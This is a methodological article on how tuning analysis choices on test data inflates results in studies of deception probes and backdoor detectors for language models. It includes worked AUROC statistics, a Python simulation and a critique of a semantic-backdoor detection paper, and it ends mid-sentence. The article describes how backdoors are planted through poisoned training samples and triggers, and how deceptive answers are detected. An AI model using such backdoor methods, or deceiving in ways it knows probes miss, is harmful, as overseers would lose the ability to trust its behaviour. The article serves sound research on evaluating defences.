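# Researcher degrees of freedom and test-set tuning in interpretability and backdoor-detection studies

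## What researcher degrees of freedom are

Researcher degrees of freedom are the analysis choices that a researcher could defensibly have made differently. In a hypothetical study, a team wants to know whether a language model's internal state reveals that the model is about to answer deceptively. The team collects 400 answers, half of them deceptive, and sets aside 200 for testing. The model has 32 layers and nobody knows beforehand which one carries the signal, so the team trains a small detector for each layer on the other 200 answers and scores all 32 detectors on the test answers. Most score around 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the layer 19 detector scores 0.81. The team's paper describes only that detector, explains why middle layers are a sensible place to look, and reports the 0.81 without the other 31 scores.

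Nobody cheated here, but the layer that scored highest probably had some luck with those 200 answers and would probably score lower on new ones. The layer is a *setting*, an analysis choice that can take several values, and one complete combination of settings is a *specification*. *Test-set tuning* means choosing a setting by its effect on the same data used for the final result. The *inflation* is the expected amount by which the reported result then exceeds its true value. It grows with the number of values tried and with the noise in each score.

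### What the studies measure

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called *activations*, and the list is often several thousand numbers long. Activations are data for mechanistic interpretability, which *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) defines as the effort to uncover the internal structures behind a model's observable behaviour.

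A *probe* is a classifier, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict a property such as "this answer is deceptive". The probe needs one list of numbers per answer, but an answer has many tokens, so the researcher also chooses a *pooling rule*, which sets which tokens' activations to average before scoring. Reasonable choices include the last token alone, every token of the answer, and every token of the question and answer together. With 32 layers to choose from, these three rules give 96 specifications, not counting the options for training the probe.

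A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as an odd phrase that makes a coding assistant write insecure code. A common way to plant one is to alter some of the training examples so that the trigger and the bad behaviour occur together. Each altered example is a *poisoned sample*, and the share of poisoned samples in the training data is the *poison rate*. Defenders look for poisoned samples before training, for triggers in the inputs of a running model, or for traces of a backdoor in a trained model, which they compare with *clean models* trained without a backdoor. People who test such a defence usually have to make the backdoors too, so they choose the trigger, the poison rate and the training recipe as well as the detector's settings.

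Probes and backdoor detectors give each case a score and flag any case that scores above a *detection threshold*. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true cases that they flag, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that they flag. For example, three inputs that contain a trigger might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, while three harmless inputs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Threshold | Triggered inputs flagged | Harmless inputs flagged | TPR | FPR |
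|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.9, 0.7 | none | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.35 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1/3 |

With the same detector and inputs, a researcher who set the threshold at 0.50 beforehand has to report a false alarm on one in three harmless inputs, while one who chose 0.65 after seeing the six scores reports none.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The six inputs make nine such pairs. The scores 0.9 and 0.7 are each higher than all three harmless scores, and 0.4 is higher than 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than 0.6. The positive case therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Reporting it removes the choice of threshold, but researchers still choose the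 layer and the pooling rule. They also choose to report AUROC instead of another metric, such as the TPR at a very low FPR.

The standard defence against this in machine learning is to divide the data. The researcher fits the weights on training data, chooses settings on validation data, and uses the test data only once, at the end, to get the number for the paper. Training and validation data are *development data*, which the researcher may look at while making choices. *Held-out data* play no part in any choice. The team in the example had a test set but used it 32 times, which turned it into validation data. The same division applies to more than individual examples. If a team tunes a backdoor detector on ten models and five trigger phrases, those models and phrases are development data, and results on new inputs to the same ten models are weak evidence of how the detector will perform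 on an eleventh.

### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used it for the decisions researchers make in any experiment, such as whether to collect more data and which observations to exclude. They simulated experiments in which no effect existed and let the simulated researcher make four common choices, which were to pick between two outcome measures, add ten participants per group if the first test was not significant, control for gender, and drop one of three conditions. With all four available, a test that should produce a false positive 5% of the time produced one 60.7% of the time. They also ran a real experiment on students and reported, truthfully but selectively, that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people nearly a year and a half younger. They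 attribute such false positives to ambiguity about the right analysis combined with the desire for a result, rather than to malice.

Their simulations concern significance tests, which many probe and backdoor papers never run. But Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, note that selective reporting also exaggerates measures of predictive performance, and AUROC is one of those. In their example, a study of oxygen levels during brain surgery, five ordinary decisions, including whether to drop or fill in missing values and whether to average by mean or median, combined to give 48 specifications.

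Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a researcher who runs a single analysis can still have a multiplicity problem, if different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable analysis. Suppose a team glanced at the activations, saw the two kinds of answer separate well in the middle layers, recalled that other papers find abstract concepts there, and trained one probe at layer 19. Had the separation appeared near the end, they would have recalled that late layers are closest to the output and chosen one of those. They correctly remember running one test, but their choice of layer depended on the data. Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing", "p-hacking" and even "researcher degrees of freedom", because researchers who know they did not fish conclude that the criticism is about somebody else. They add that multiplicity matters much less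 where real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise, which is true for probes as well.

The closest precedent for activation studies is in neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, criticised what they called double dipping, the use of one data set both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. They scanned people's brains while they looked at pictures and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scans, they picked out the voxels, the small cells of the brain image, that responded differently between conditions. They then split the scans into a training half and a test half. A classifier identified both the picture's category and the viewer's task with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when they put random numbers through the same procedure. When they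 selected voxels without using the test half, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the task, so the task result was an artefact of selection. Accuracy for category fell to about 75% but remained significant, so that result was real but overstated.

The deception study did nearly the same thing with layers instead of voxels. In both cases the split between training and test data looks clean, but the selection had already used the test data. The random numbers also showed the *null*, the distribution of results to expect when there is no real effect. For that procedure it was near 90%, where a reader would have assumed 50%. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also note that a flat boundary in 100 dimensions can always separate 100 points, even random ones, which matters for probes. As far as they knew, nobody in their field scored a classifier on its own training data. They treat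 selection as a cruder form of the same fitting, since it gives each voxel a weight of one or zero, and this form had made it into published work. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis that selected data this way, though Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think all 57 were wrong in their main claims.

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) argued that published correlations between brain activity and personality, often above 0.8, were higher than the limited reliability of the two measurements should allow. Researchers largely accepted that selection bias could inflate such correlations, but disagreed considerably about how many studies it had affected and how badly.

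Machine learning has similar problems. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues compared errors in psychology and machine learning at each stage of research, from gathering data to writing up claims, and found many that match. Psychologists tend towards analyses that yield statistical significance, and machine-learning researchers towards choices that put their method ahead on a benchmark. Researchers in both fields transform data after seeing how the transformation affects the result. Psychology typically suffers from small samples and noisy measurements, while machine learning suffers from tuning that is hard to follow and often left out of papers. Hullman and colleagues warn against adopting the other field's safeguards, such as a train/test split, as a sign of rigor without asking whether they fit the problem.

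Activation and backdoor studies seem exposed to the problems of both psychology and machine learning. "This direction in the activations represents deception" is a claim about a hidden cause, much like a psychologist's, but the evidence for it is usually a machine-learning score, often on data that the same team built for the purpose. Trying many variants is also easy. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, observes that the cost of recruiting human participants discourages researchers from trying one more variant, while another run with an AI agent takes seconds and pennies and may go unreported in the paper. Once a team has stored a model's activations, testing one more layer takes even less time and money.

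### Three problems that people mistake for tuning

Random variation makes results differ between training runs that use different random seeds (the numbers that set off the computer's random choices), even when the researcher has made no choices. Rivière and Trott (2025), cited in *Position* (2026), found that the layers of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most responsible for telling word senses apart varied from seed to seed. People confuse random variation with tuning because a lucky run, like a tuned result, will look worse when repeated. But an unselected run is about as likely to be unlucky as lucky, so random variation adds noise without the upward bias that tuning adds. Running five seeds and reporting only the best does add that bias, so it counts as tuning.

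The seed may also matter much less than the researcher's choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) traced one behaviour of GPT-2 small, an old language model, to its internal components under thousands of specifications, and found that 73% of pairs of specifications gave different accounts of it. Fixing the seed lowered that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while fixing the evaluation metric lowered it by almost 14 points. The seed only picked the prompts, so the comparison leaves out randomness in training, and it covers one model and one task.

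Mahale starts from work by Méloux and colleagues, who argued that a behaviour can have more than one mechanistic explanation that meets the field's own criteria. In the deception study, probes at layers 17, 19 and 22 might all score 0.78 on any amount of fresh data. The claim that "the model represents deception at layer 19" would then be wrong even though the score was right. More held-out data of the same sort could not settle the question, because every candidate would pass. The team would need a test that distinguishes the candidates, such as altering the activations at each layer in turn and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

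A study can measure something other than what it claims to measure. If the deceptive answers in a data set are longer than the honest ones, a probe that detects length will score well on the test data and on any later data with the same flaw. Such a study lacks construct validity, which means that a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to capture. Hullman and colleagues find that criticism of data practices in machine learning often centres on construct validity. The problem can survive demanding checks. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that a component can matter for behaviour, carry information that a probe can decode, and have effects that reverse when researchers undo its removal, without having the role they assign to it. Showing that it has that role requires an intervention matched to the role. Similarly, if every backdoored model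 had extra training and no clean model did, a backdoor detector may have learned to detect the extra training.

### Exploring and testing

None of this makes it wrong to try 32 layers. Lonsdorf points out in the glossary entry *Researcher degrees of freedom* that the term itself carries no blame, although people often use it for the abuse of flexibility. Simmons and colleagues said in 2011 that researchers should explore, then either report the work as exploration or follow it with an exact replication of the analysis that worked. Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow researchers to fit models as complicated as they like to one half of a divided data set, as long as they never use any of the other half to iterate between exploring and confirming.

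In practice, exploratory and confirmatory analysis are hard to keep separate, partly because the work takes so long. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers alternating for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" statistics until they no longer know which came first, an experience many people who have trained probes will recognise. Vaccaro recommends disclosing the history. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is often legitimate development work, but readers need to know about it, because the researcher may have kept the fifteenth prompt precisely because it produced the expected pattern.

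One stricter remedy is *pre-registration*, a dated, unalterable record of the analysis and its decision rule, made before anyone sees the result. *False-Positive Citations* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018), which looks back on the same researchers' earlier paper, singles it out as especially important. Another is *multiverse analysis*, in which the researcher runs every defensible specification and reports the whole range of results. Either would have helped the team with the deception probe. They could have reported all 32 scores and offered layer 19 as a guess for others to check, or they could have committed to layer 19 in writing, collected 200 new answers, scored them once and published the result, whatever it was.

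## How much picking the best setting inflates a result

The layer 19 detector scored 0.81, while most other layers scored around 0.70. To work out how much of that difference was luck, the team needs to know how much a single score typically differs from its true value, and how much the best of 32 scores does.

### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose a researcher tries k settings and all of them have the same true score T, the score they would get on an endless supply of test cases. On a finite test set each one gets T plus an error. The errors average zero over many possible test sets, and their typical size is the *standard error*, written σ. For a score like AUROC the errors roughly follow a normal distribution unless the score is close to 1, so

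measured score = T + σ × z

where z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The setting with the highest measured score is the one with the highest z. Averaging over test sets gives

expected best score = T + σ × E(k)

where E(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. The inflation is therefore σ × E(k).

If one draw falls below x with probability Φ(x), then k independent draws all fall below x with probability Φ(x)^k. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives E(k) = k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx, where φ is the normal density. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general form of this integral and a few lines of code to evaluate it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*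 (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates E(k) as (0.2069 ln(ln k) + 0.942)⁴, which can be evaluated on a calculator.

Many people remember √(2 ln k), which is an upper bound on E(k), the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times each draw, and that sum has expected value k·exp(t²/2). The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so exp(t·E(k)) is at most k·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E(k) ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k). The proof doesn't assume independence, so the bound also holds for settings whose errors are correlated. The bound is fairly loose, though. *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* compares it with a simulation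 of 4,096 draws, where the average maximum was 3.63 and the bound is 4.08.

| Settings tried (k) | Expected maximum E(k) | Upper bound √(2 ln k) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.63 |
| 96 | 2.49 | 3.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

Inflation grows fastest over the first few settings. Trying a dozen already gives half the inflation of trying a thousand, so having tried only a few settings is a weaker defense than it sounds. Going from the 32 layers to all 96 combinations of layer and pooling rule raises E(k) only from 2.07 to 2.49.

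All of this assumes that the settings are equally good. If they are not, the inflation is smaller, because the winner's error can never be larger than the largest error among all the settings. With two equally good settings, the winner's score is too high by 0.56σ on average. If one is truly better by 3σ, it nearly always wins, and the inflation drops to about 0.06σ. Researchers therefore can't correct a tuned score by simply subtracting σ × E(k), because the right amount depends on how far apart the true scores are, which they don't know. *Estimating Maximum Expected Value Through Gaussian Approximation* states more generally that taking the highest of several sample averages overestimates the highest true average, and that no unbiased estimator exists.

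### The standard error of an AUROC

The formula most people use comes from radiology. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, wanted to know how much the AUROC of a doctor reading scans would vary from one sample of patients to another. For a true AUROC of A, with P positive and N negative cases, they give

σ = √{ [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N) }

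Q₁ is the probability that two random positive cases both score above one random negative case, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive case scores above two random negative ones. Both depend only slightly on the exact distribution of the scores, and Hanley and McNeil recommend the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

The last two terms in the numerator are there because pairs share cases. Fifty positive and fifty negative cases make 2,500 pairs, but each case appears in 50 of them, so one odd case affects 50 pairs at once. At A = 0.5, Q₁ and Q₂ are both 1/3, the numerator is 0.25 + 49 × 0.0833 + 49 × 0.0833 = 8.417, and the standard error is σ = √(8.417/2500) = 0.058. If the pairs were independent, it would be 0.01. Halving σ requires four times as many cases.

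With the deception study's 100 test answers of each kind and a true AUROC of 0.70, the formula gives σ = 0.037. If all 32 layers had a true AUROC of 0.70 and their errors were independent, the best layer would score 0.70 + 2.07 × 0.037, or about 0.78, on average. It would score 0.81 or more about 4% of the time. So luck could account for most of layer 19's lead, though probably not all of it.

### Thirty-two layers with nothing to find

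Suppose a smaller study uses 50 deceptive and 50 honest answers, and the model's activations carry no information about deception. Every probe then has a true AUROC of 0.5, and its measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.058. If we treat the 32 layers as independent, the best layer's measured AUROC averages 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058 = 0.62, which many people would call weak but promising.

The team can still be misled if it tests the layers for significance one at a time. In a one-sided test, a layer is significant at the 5% level if its AUROC is above 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.058 = 0.595. Each useless layer has a 95% chance of staying below that, so all 32 stay below it with probability 0.95³² = 0.19. There is therefore an 81% chance that at least one layer comes out "significant".

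Each layer of a language model adds to the previous layer's output, so probes on neighbouring layers tend to get the same answers wrong, and their scores are not independent. A simple model splits the error in each layer's score into a part shared by all layers and a part specific to that layer. If the errors of any two layers have correlation r, the layer-specific part has standard deviation σ√(1 − r). The shared part moves all the scores up or down together, so it doesn't affect which layer scores highest, and it averages out to zero. The inflation is therefore σ√(1 − r) × E(k). With r = 0.8, the best useless layer scores about 0.55 on average instead of 0.62, and the chance of at least one significant layer falls from 81% to about 22%, which is still more than four times the nominal 5%.

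Mandl and colleagues measured how much the overlap between specifications reduces false positives. They kept their oxygen measurements but replaced the patients' outcomes with coin flips, then ran all 48 of their specifications. In about 70% of data sets with 100 patients, at least one specification was significant at the 5% level. With 48 independent tests it would have been 91%, so the 48 specifications produced a false positive about as often as roughly 24 independent tests would. With 3,000 patients the figure was 76%. More data did not reduce the false positives, because each test's significance threshold accounts for the sample size and the search still tries 48 specifications.

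Leaving the sign of the effect open also widens the search. Suppose the team measures something simple, such as the average size of the activations, instead of training a probe, and doesn't decide beforehand whether deceptive answers should score high or low. A layer with an AUROC of 0.38 is then as good as one with 0.62, because the team can flip the score and offer an explanation for that direction. Thirty-two layers with a free choice of sign behave almost exactly like 64 layers with a fixed sign. The best layer's AUROC averages 0.64, and the chance that at least one layer passes the 0.595 bar in either direction rises from 81% to 97%. Even a single layer averages 0.55 if the sign is free. A probe trained on labelled examples mostly avoids this because its training sets the sign, unless the team flips it after seeing the test score.

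Ten lines of Python are enough to check these numbers. The program generates random, normally distributed scores for n positive and n negative cases under each of k settings, computes the AUROC for each setting, and keeps the highest.

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
n, k, r, shift, best = 50, 32, 0.0, 0.0, []
for run in range(5000):
    shared, own = rng.normal(size=(2*n, 1)), rng.normal(size=(2*n, k))
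    score = r**0.5 * shared + (1 - r)**0.5 * own
    score[:n] += shift
    auroc = (score[:n, None] > score[None, n:]).mean(axis=(0, 1))
    best.append(auroc.max())
print(np.mean(best), np.mean(np.array(best) > 0.595))
```

With these values, the two printed numbers should be close to 0.62 and 0.81. The parameter r is the correlation between the scores that two settings give the same case, and the correlation between their AUROC errors is close to r. If `shift` is 1.19, every setting has a true AUROC of 0.80, which is where the next example starts.

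### Two equal detectors, one of them tuned

Most papers compare methods, so the more common problem is an inflated gap between two methods' scores. Suppose two detectors both have a true AUROC of 0.80 and are tested on 50 positive and 50 negative cases. The researcher invented the first detector, so she tries 20 settings and reports the best result. She runs the second, which someone else invented, once with its default settings.

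At A = 0.80, the formula gives Q₁ = 0.667, Q₂ = 0.711 and σ = 0.0445. The default run averages 0.80, while the tuned detector averages 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.0445 = 0.883. Tuning appears to improve the result by about 0.08, even though the two detectors are equally good.

| Test cases per class | Correlation between settings' errors | Standard error | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.0445 | 0.083 |
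| 50 | 0.8 | 0.0445 | 0.037 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.0140 | 0.026 |

Hanley and McNeil's tables show how hard it is to tell such a gap from a real one. If each method is scored on separate cases, a researcher needs 176 positive and 176 negative cases per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves derived from the same cases* (1983) covers methods scored on the same cases, where the correlation between the two AUROCs makes the standard error of the difference smaller. But a study with 50 cases per class often cannot distinguish a real improvement of 0.08 from one that came entirely from tuning.

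The larger test set shrinks the gap between the detectors but doesn't change how often the tuned one wins. All 21 scores, 20 from the tuned detector and one from the other detector's default run, come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. The researcher's own tuned detector therefore comes out ahead 20 times in 21, or about 95% of the time, with either 50 or 500 test cases per class. This holds at any correlation, provided the default run's errors are as correlated with the tuned runs' errors as those are with one another.

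Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found this inflation in ordinary machine learning, using 13 standard classification data sets and a classifier with only two settings to tune. In one procedure, they chose the settings on all the data before dividing it into training and test parts. In the other, they chose the settings afresh inside each training part, which is nested selection (covered in "Choosing settings on separate data and deciding what to hold out"). The first procedure gave a lower error on all 13 data sets. On the breast cancer data, the error was 26.3% with the first procedure and 27.5% with nested selection. Three different classifiers, all evaluated with nested selection, differed by about 0.2 percentage points on that data set, so the bias was several times larger than the difference a paper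 would be trying to report.

They then tried a shortcut that many published papers had used, which was to choose settings on the first five random splits of each data set and reuse the median values on all the splits. When they used the shortcut for one classifier and evaluated the other two cleanly, the first had an average rank of 1.2 against 2.4 for each of the others, a statistically significant difference. With clean evaluation for all three, the ranks were 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Part of the advantage came from test data leaking into the choice of settings. In an experiment with artificial data and no data reused, the shortcut still made the error look too low, because settings pooled from five samples vary less than those a user would get from one.

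In the simple model, giving two methods the same amount of tuning makes the comparison fair. If two detectors each get the best of 20 settings, with equal noise, both are inflated by 0.083 and the gap between them averages zero. But Cawley and Talbot found that equal tuning often doesn't make comparisons fair in practice. Applying the same shortcut to two classifiers helped one significantly more than the other on 5 of the 13 data sets, and in another test the shortcut helped most when the way of choosing settings was least reliable.

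Adding settings to tune can also make the chosen method worse. One study compared a classifier that used a single width setting for all input features with a version that had a separate width for each. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it would do at least as well. On the heart disease data, its error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version, even though its tuning score was better. A researcher relying on that score would have chosen the worse classifier and reported an improvement.

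### Tuning on the gap

A researcher may choose a shared setting, such as the layer or the prompt format, because it gives the largest gap between the favoured detector and its rival. This is worse than tuning each detector on its own score, because it selects for bad luck for the rival as well as good luck for the favourite. The error in the gap has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − q)), where q is the correlation between the two detectors' errors on the same cases. With 50 cases per class, 20 settings and gap errors that are independent across settings, two equal detectors would show an average gap of 0.118 if q is 0, and 0.053 if q is 0.8. Tuning each detector on its own score with equal effort would give an average gap of zero for either value of q.

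Picking the best setting can also inflate a result when there is no measurement noise. Suppose a new detector's true scores are 0.86 at layer 12 and 0.78 at layer 20, and an old detector's are 0.85 and 0.66. A researcher who uses each detector's best layer reports a gap of 0.01. One who chooses the layer with the largest gap reports 0.12 at layer 20, though nobody who wanted to detect anything would use either detector there. Researchers can easily do this by accident if they try several experimental set-ups and keep the one where "the difference is clearest".

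### Why a significance test assumes one specification

A p-value is the probability that a particular test would give a result at least this strong if there were no effect. The calculation assumes that the researcher would have run that test and no other. If she would have reported whichever of 100 tests came out best, the p-value should instead be the probability that the best of 100 results would be at least this strong if there were no effect.

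*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) is a small-sample example of this inflation. It considers an authority that asks a company to train an image classifier and then checks whether the company has planted a backdoor. The backdoors are "semantic", meaning that the trigger is a kind of natural image. For example, a backdoored model might classify pictures of fruit as horses. The authority trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models itself, and judges a new model by how far its outputs are from those of the clean ones. The paper measures success with Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 14 models of each kind, J depends only on how many of the 28 the detector gets right.

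A detector that guesses by coin flip would get at least 18 of 28 right 9.2% of the time and at least 19 right 4.4% of the time. So 19 correct, a J of 0.36, is the lowest score that is significant at the 5% level.

The bar of 19 correct is right for one detector chosen beforehand. Berta and colleagues evaluated every combination of five sets of images for comparing models, five ways to measure the distance between two outputs and four ways to combine the distances, which makes 100 specifications for each group of 28 models. If these were 100 independent detectors guessing at random, the probability that at least one would get 19 or more correct is about 99%, and the best would average between 20 and 21. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the bar would have to be 23 correct, or a J of 0.64. The 100 specifications are all tested on the same 28 models and must overlap a lot, so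 the right bar is somewhere between 19 and 23. It can be found by repeating the whole search on shuffled labels (see "Comparing a result with what the same search finds by chance").

Berta and colleagues' main result holds after correcting for picking the best setting. Many of the combinations got all 28 models right. Random guessing would do this about four times in a billion, and even with 100 tries the chance is less than one in a million. The correction matters for the middling scores, which in this study belong mostly to the rival methods. One of them, SCALE-UP, was designed to spot suspicious inputs, so Berta and colleagues had to adapt it to judge whole models. They chose the detection threshold that gave the highest J on the same 28 models, and reported the best of four ways to combine scores. With a threshold chosen this way, a useless detector gets an average J of 0.20 and reaches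 the "significant" 0.36 about 17% of the time, even before choosing between the four. SCALE-UP's nine scores on one of the two main data sets average 0.21, so it may have detected nothing there. Because this tuning raised SCALE-UP's scores, Berta and colleagues' claim to have beaten it is safe.

### A setting that fits one data set

The inflation described so far comes from noise, which shrinks with more cases. A setting can also be truly better on the data set or attack used for testing but no better anywhere else. The measured score then combines the setting's general quality, its fit to this data set, and noise. Picking the highest score favours settings that are lucky in their fit or their noise, and collecting more cases from the same data set reduces only the noise.

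Suppose that the detector with 20 settings and a true AUROC of 0.80 also fits the data set better under some settings than others, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between settings. With 50 cases per class, this variation and the sampling error combine to a standard deviation of √(0.0445² + 0.03²) = 0.054, and the winning setting's AUROC will be about 0.10 lower on a different data set. The loss is still about 0.06 with 500 cases per class and 0.056 with unlimited cases. With unlimited cases, the drop would appear only on a different data set, because fresh cases from the same one would give the same score.

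Berta and colleagues' results include a clear example of this inflation. They first tested their 100 specifications on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and concluded that the best images for comparing two models are either ordinary test images or test images altered to fool the model. They later tried two more data sets with normally trained models. The table shows J for each choice of images, with the other settings fixed.

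| Images used to compare models | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | Imagewoof (dog breeds) | VGGFace2 (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Altered test images | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Training images | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Images generated from the model | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.07 |

Test images were best or tied for best on the first two data sets but second worst on dog breeds. Training images were among the worst choices on dog breeds and the best on faces. Some of this is noise, since judging one more model correctly changes J by 0.07, but noise is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.07 and 0.71 on faces.

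The best choice also depends on the attack. On Imagenette models trained to resist small image changes, J was 1.00 with test images and 0.86 with generated images. Berta and colleagues then included attackers who knew about the detector and trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean one. On this mixture, with a larger set of reference models, J was 0.48 with test images and 0.72 with generated images. Testing only the first attack would have led them to recommend test images.

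They argue that the method is robust across data sets because the authority decides which data set to use and can select images that work for it. This is fair for the data set, since the authority can train its own backdoored models on the same data and use them to select the images. But the authority doesn't control which attack the company uses. The images that work best against the authority's own backdoors may fail against the company's, and the authority wouldn't find out if it tested only on its own kind of backdoor.

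## Activation studies: finding the settings that move a result

Inflation grows with the number of specifications a team could have reported, so estimating it requires a list of the settings. In the deception study, the team chose among 32 layers and three pooling rules. It also chose the instructions that made the model lie, the honest answers to compare with the lies, and the metric. Another competent team would have made some of those choices differently.

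### Listing the settings

A researcher can list the settings by going through the code from the raw inputs to the reported number and noting each place where the code would also have run with a different value. For each setting, the researcher records the reported value, every other value the team tried, and the values used in other published studies. The list includes library defaults, since the library's developers chose them.

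Some settings come up only in studies that look for a *circuit*, the part of a model that produces a particular behaviour. A circuit consists of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them, called *edges*. To find out whether a component matters, researchers *ablate* it, which means replacing its activations, and measure how much the model's output changes. The replacement might be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on a different input.

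| Setting | Some values it can take |
|---|---|
| Layer | Any layer, or several together |
| Tokens pooled | Last token, first five tokens, whole answer, whole answer except the last five tokens |
| Normalisation | None, or rescaling each activation to mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Prompt wording | "Always tell the truth", "Be honest in your responses" |
| Contrast data | The same statement under the opposite instruction, the same sentence with a name swapped, the same input with random noise added |
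| Metric | AUROC, TPR at a low FPR, change in the model's preference for the right word |
| Ablation method | Zero, average, activation from another input |
| Size threshold | How many edges a circuit keeps, or how well it must perform |
| Seed | Which prompts the code samples, how training starts |

Several of these settings can change a conclusion. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the input can lead to different interpretations of the same model. They recommended corrupting the input by swapping words, because some other methods may push the model into behaviour it doesn't show on normal text. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, measured how well published circuits capture the full model's performance,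 and found that small, reasonable-looking changes in the ablation method often gave significantly different scores. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, list five principles for inferring mechanisms, preceded by a "Principle 0" that every such inference depends on how the researcher measured.

The largest effect of this kind comes from Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They tested each circuit in two ways, once keeping every outgoing edge of any component the circuit uses and once keeping only the edges the search had selected. Keeping every outgoing edge raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

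Not every value on the list belongs in the analysis. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) distinguish decisions whose alternatives are practically equivalent (Type E), those where the researcher has grounds to prefer some alternatives (Type N), and those where nobody knows whether the alternatives are equivalent (Type U). Only Type E choices are really arbitrary. Del Giudice and Gangestad would also have researchers explore Type U choices, but label that work as exploratory.

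Pooling can be a Type N decision. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on short factual statements and left out the last five tokens of each. By the end of a statement like "The blue whale is the largest mammal", its truth or falsity is settled, so a probe that reads those tokens might detect falsehood instead of the intention to deceive. For a team that wants to detect intention, averaging over the whole answer measures something else and shouldn't be in the grid.

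Adding poor alternatives out of caution does harm, because the combinations multiply. Suppose a study has five settings with two values each, and one value of each is clearly better. Only one of the 32 specifications, or 3%, uses the better value for every setting. With three values each, only one in 243 does, or 0.4%, and the median result mostly reflects analyses with at least one poor choice.

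The researcher should also remove duplicate analyses. *Assessing the Robustness of Mediation Analysis Results Using Multiverse Analysis* recommends checking whether two options lead to the same data, since one is then redundant. For example, some ablation methods never use the corrupted input, so crossing them with four kinds of corruption would count each of their results four times.

### Running every specification

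Once the list is settled, the researcher can run a multiverse analysis on every remaining combination. Steegen and colleagues proposed the method in 2016 for choices in data processing, and the name now covers several similar methods. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015), by the psychologists behind *False-Positive Psychology*, introduced one of these. The researcher first identifies the specifications that are justified, valid and not redundant, then plots their results, and finally tests all the specifications jointly.

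The plot has two parts. The upper part shows the results in order of size, and the lower part shows which values produced each one. Suppose the deception team keeps two layers, two pooling rules and two wordings of the instruction. With invented scores, the curve looks like this when turned on its side:

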